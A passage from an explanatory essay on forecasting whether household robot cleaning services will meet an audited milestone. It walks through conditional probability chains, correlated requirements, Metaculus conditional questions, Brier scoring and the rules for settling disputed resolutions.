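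Gatsby would be the most interesting case if PYMNTS is right that its service runs with no live human operator. Fast Company reported that a person can take over for harder jobs. Both reports could be true if takeovers are rare, and counting the visits in which a person intervened would settle the question. Payne (2026), in *Gatsby first humanoid residential cleaning in US*, adds that the company was founded only in January 2026 and doesn't make its own robots. It could presumably switch to a better robot as soon as one is on sale, so its results from May may soon be a poor guide to how well the service performs.

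No company has passed even the one-chore version, mainly because nobody has run 100 audited first visits. Sunday's laundry robot is probably the closest.

### One step at a time

A forecaster could guess the probability of the full milestone directly, but it is easier to find the weak points in a guess by breaking it into steps. Each step needs a *conditional* probability, meaning the chance that it happens if all the earlier ones have. Multiplying them gives the chance that everything happens. The percentages here are invented to show the method:

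| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A public service reaches the required size in time | 80% | 80% |
| Its company starts a registered, audited test | 40% | 32% |
| The service stays within the damage limits | 80% | 26% |
| At least 279 first visits succeed (supervised service) | 50% | 13% |
| At most 21 visits need human help (subsidised service) | 82% | 10% |
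| Prices match a cleaner's and cover costs (full milestone) | 89% | 9% |

The last two percentages are high for such difficult requirements because a robot that has passed the earlier steps is probably very good.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that some general advance, such as training on far more video of people, makes robots much better in unfamiliar homes by 2029. The requirements for first-visit success, human help and price each have a 90% chance of being met if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each requirement therefore has a 50% chance overall.

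The chance of meeting all three requirements is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% obtained by multiplying their separate probabilities (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Once a robot has met the requirement for first-visit success, there is a 90% chance that the advance has happened, so the chance of meeting the limit on human help rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). After it meets both, the chance of meeting the price requirement rises to 89%. Using 12.5% instead of 36.5% would reduce the result for the whole table from 9% to about 3%.

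In Figure's test, pretraining on its Index videos greatly improved performance on all three chores, which is evidence that one advance can help with several chores at once. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. It is uncertain whether robots will keep improving with more data, but if they do, they will probably improve at all three chores together.

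Meeting some requirements can make others harder to meet, though. For example, a company might cut costs by giving each operator more robots, and customers might then refuse more jobs. A forecaster should consider how each step affects the next rather than automatically raise every conditional probability.

### A good robot that nobody audits

The least likely step in the invented forecast is getting an audit (40%), not anything the robots must do. Raising the chance of an audit to 80% would double the final probability from about 9% to 19%, while making the price requirement certain would raise it only to 10%.

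This is a version of what Parallel Forecast calls a trivial pathway. Its example is a question about when software without hard-coded knowledge will play Angry Birds better than any human. Few people enter the yearly competition, so the answer depends mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill decides to try. Similarly, the household milestone could resolve No even if a robot had cleaned a million kitchens superbly, because its maker never allowed an audit.

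Dropping the audit would let companies' own figures decide the question. It is better to keep the audit and add a second question: *if a company starts a registered test before July 2029, will the full milestone be met?* With the numbers above, the probability is 29%, compared with 9% for the original question. Seeing both forecasts helps readers separate doubt about the robots from doubt about the audit.

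Metaculus calls its format for this a conditional pair. One question is the parent (will a test start?) and another is the child (will the milestone be met?). Forecasters give the child's probability for each answer to the parent. If no test starts, Metaculus doesn't score the forecast that assumed one. The child question should repeat its conditions in full, because Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns that rules that depend on another question can hide important complexity.

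The 29% applies to companies that choose to be tested. Those companies probably have better robots than the ones that refuse, so the figure likely overstates the chance that a typical company would pass if a government made the audit compulsory.

### Scoring two forecasters

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a probability was from the outcome. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

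Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by misreporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% and says so expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If they say 10% instead, they expect a worse score of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.25.

Suppose the two people who disagreed about NEO forecast all four versions. By 2030 a service has passed the one-chore and supervised tests but not the other two:

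| Version | Outcome | Enthusiast | Score | Sceptic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chore | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.1600 |
| Supervised service | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 20% | 0.6400 |
| Subsidised service | No | 50% | 0.2500 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Full milestone | No | 40% | 0.1600 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Average | | | 0.126 | | 0.201 |

The sceptic looks far better on the full milestone alone, but the enthusiast wins across all four versions because the sceptic gave only a 20% chance to something that happened. This is another reason to ask about the weaker versions, though four related questions are much weaker evidence of skill than four unrelated ones. A single company's bankruptcy in 2028 might have made all four answers No.

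Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.108 for its community's forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. The enthusiast's score of 0.126 doesn't necessarily mean worse forecasting, since the Metaculus questions may have been easier.

### When people dispute the result

Even careful wording leaves gaps. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell dishes made from cultured animal products for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to decide.

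*Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts two approaches to such gaps: writing all the details at the start, or stating general principles and a procedure for settling details as they come up. The household milestone needs many of its details written at the start, because companies have to plan for the test and forecasters have to know what they are predicting. It can name a panel of three people with no stake in any robot company to settle the rest. Metaculus similarly gives a "Resolution Council" of one or more named people the final word on its most important questions.

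The panel should follow the wording where it is clear, even if a good robot seems to fail unfairly. Where the wording is unclear, the panel should choose the reading that better fits the milestone's purpose, which is to find out whether households can pay to have a machine finish their chores. It should also rule on likely cases early. Metaculus warns that clarifying an open question can hurt people who read it differently, and it prefers to clarify questions while they are new.

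Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. A company's loss of its operators' records should not lead to either resolution. If missing records led to an Ambiguous result, a company with something to hide would have a good reason to lose them, so any visit without complete records should count as both a failure and an intervention.

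The question also needs the sentence that makes the auditor's figures decisive. By default, Metaculus treats a question as being about the true answer and a named source as only a way to find it, so someone could argue for Yes without any audit by claiming the robot was obviously good enough. The panel should still correct the result if the auditor later withdraws the report.

A company could close partway through a 300-visit test, after 180 visits and eight failures. The 120 missing visits count as failures, so the company hasn't met the milestone. Its results would have passed a test planned for 180 visits, where the limit is 11 failures, but if companies could stop when their results were good, the 5% limit on lucky passes would no longer hold. The main question stays open in case another company meets the milestone. The conditional question also stays open, rather than being annulled,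 because a test did start. If closing annulled it, a company approaching its 22nd failure could shut down the service to avoid a No. The auditor should still publish the 180 results, which would be better evidence about home robots than anything available in 2026.

A specialised machine that does one chore well can pass only the one-chore version of the milestone. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% accepted. That is a real service, but counting it as "household work" would be what Parallel Forecast calls a spurious resolution, which fits a question's wording but not its intent. Its example is a question about deaths in the South China Sea that resolves Yes because a warship accidentally runs over a fishing boat. A reader quoted by 周 had a similar worry about Sunday's robot and asked whether folding clothes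 was its only skill.

If a company sends three specialised machines and they do all three jobs without help, the service should pass, because the household gets the same result as it would from one humanoid. The model wording uses "service" and "robots" for this reason. But if the customer has to feed shirts into the folding machine one at a time, that counts as a human intervention on every laundry visit.

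Watching alone does not count as an intervention, but the panel may have to decide about a robot that halts unless somebody presses a button every ten minutes to confirm that all is well. Every such visit includes an intervention because the robot needed the button press to continue, even if the operator never otherwise touched the controls.

A company could still meet the limit on human help by assigning one silent watcher to each robot. It would probably fail on price, because it has to pay the watchers. In the earlier cost example, each accepted six-hour job costs about $254 with a full-time operator and a 93% acceptance rate, compared with $150 for a human clean. With one watcher for every ten robots, the cost is about $109.
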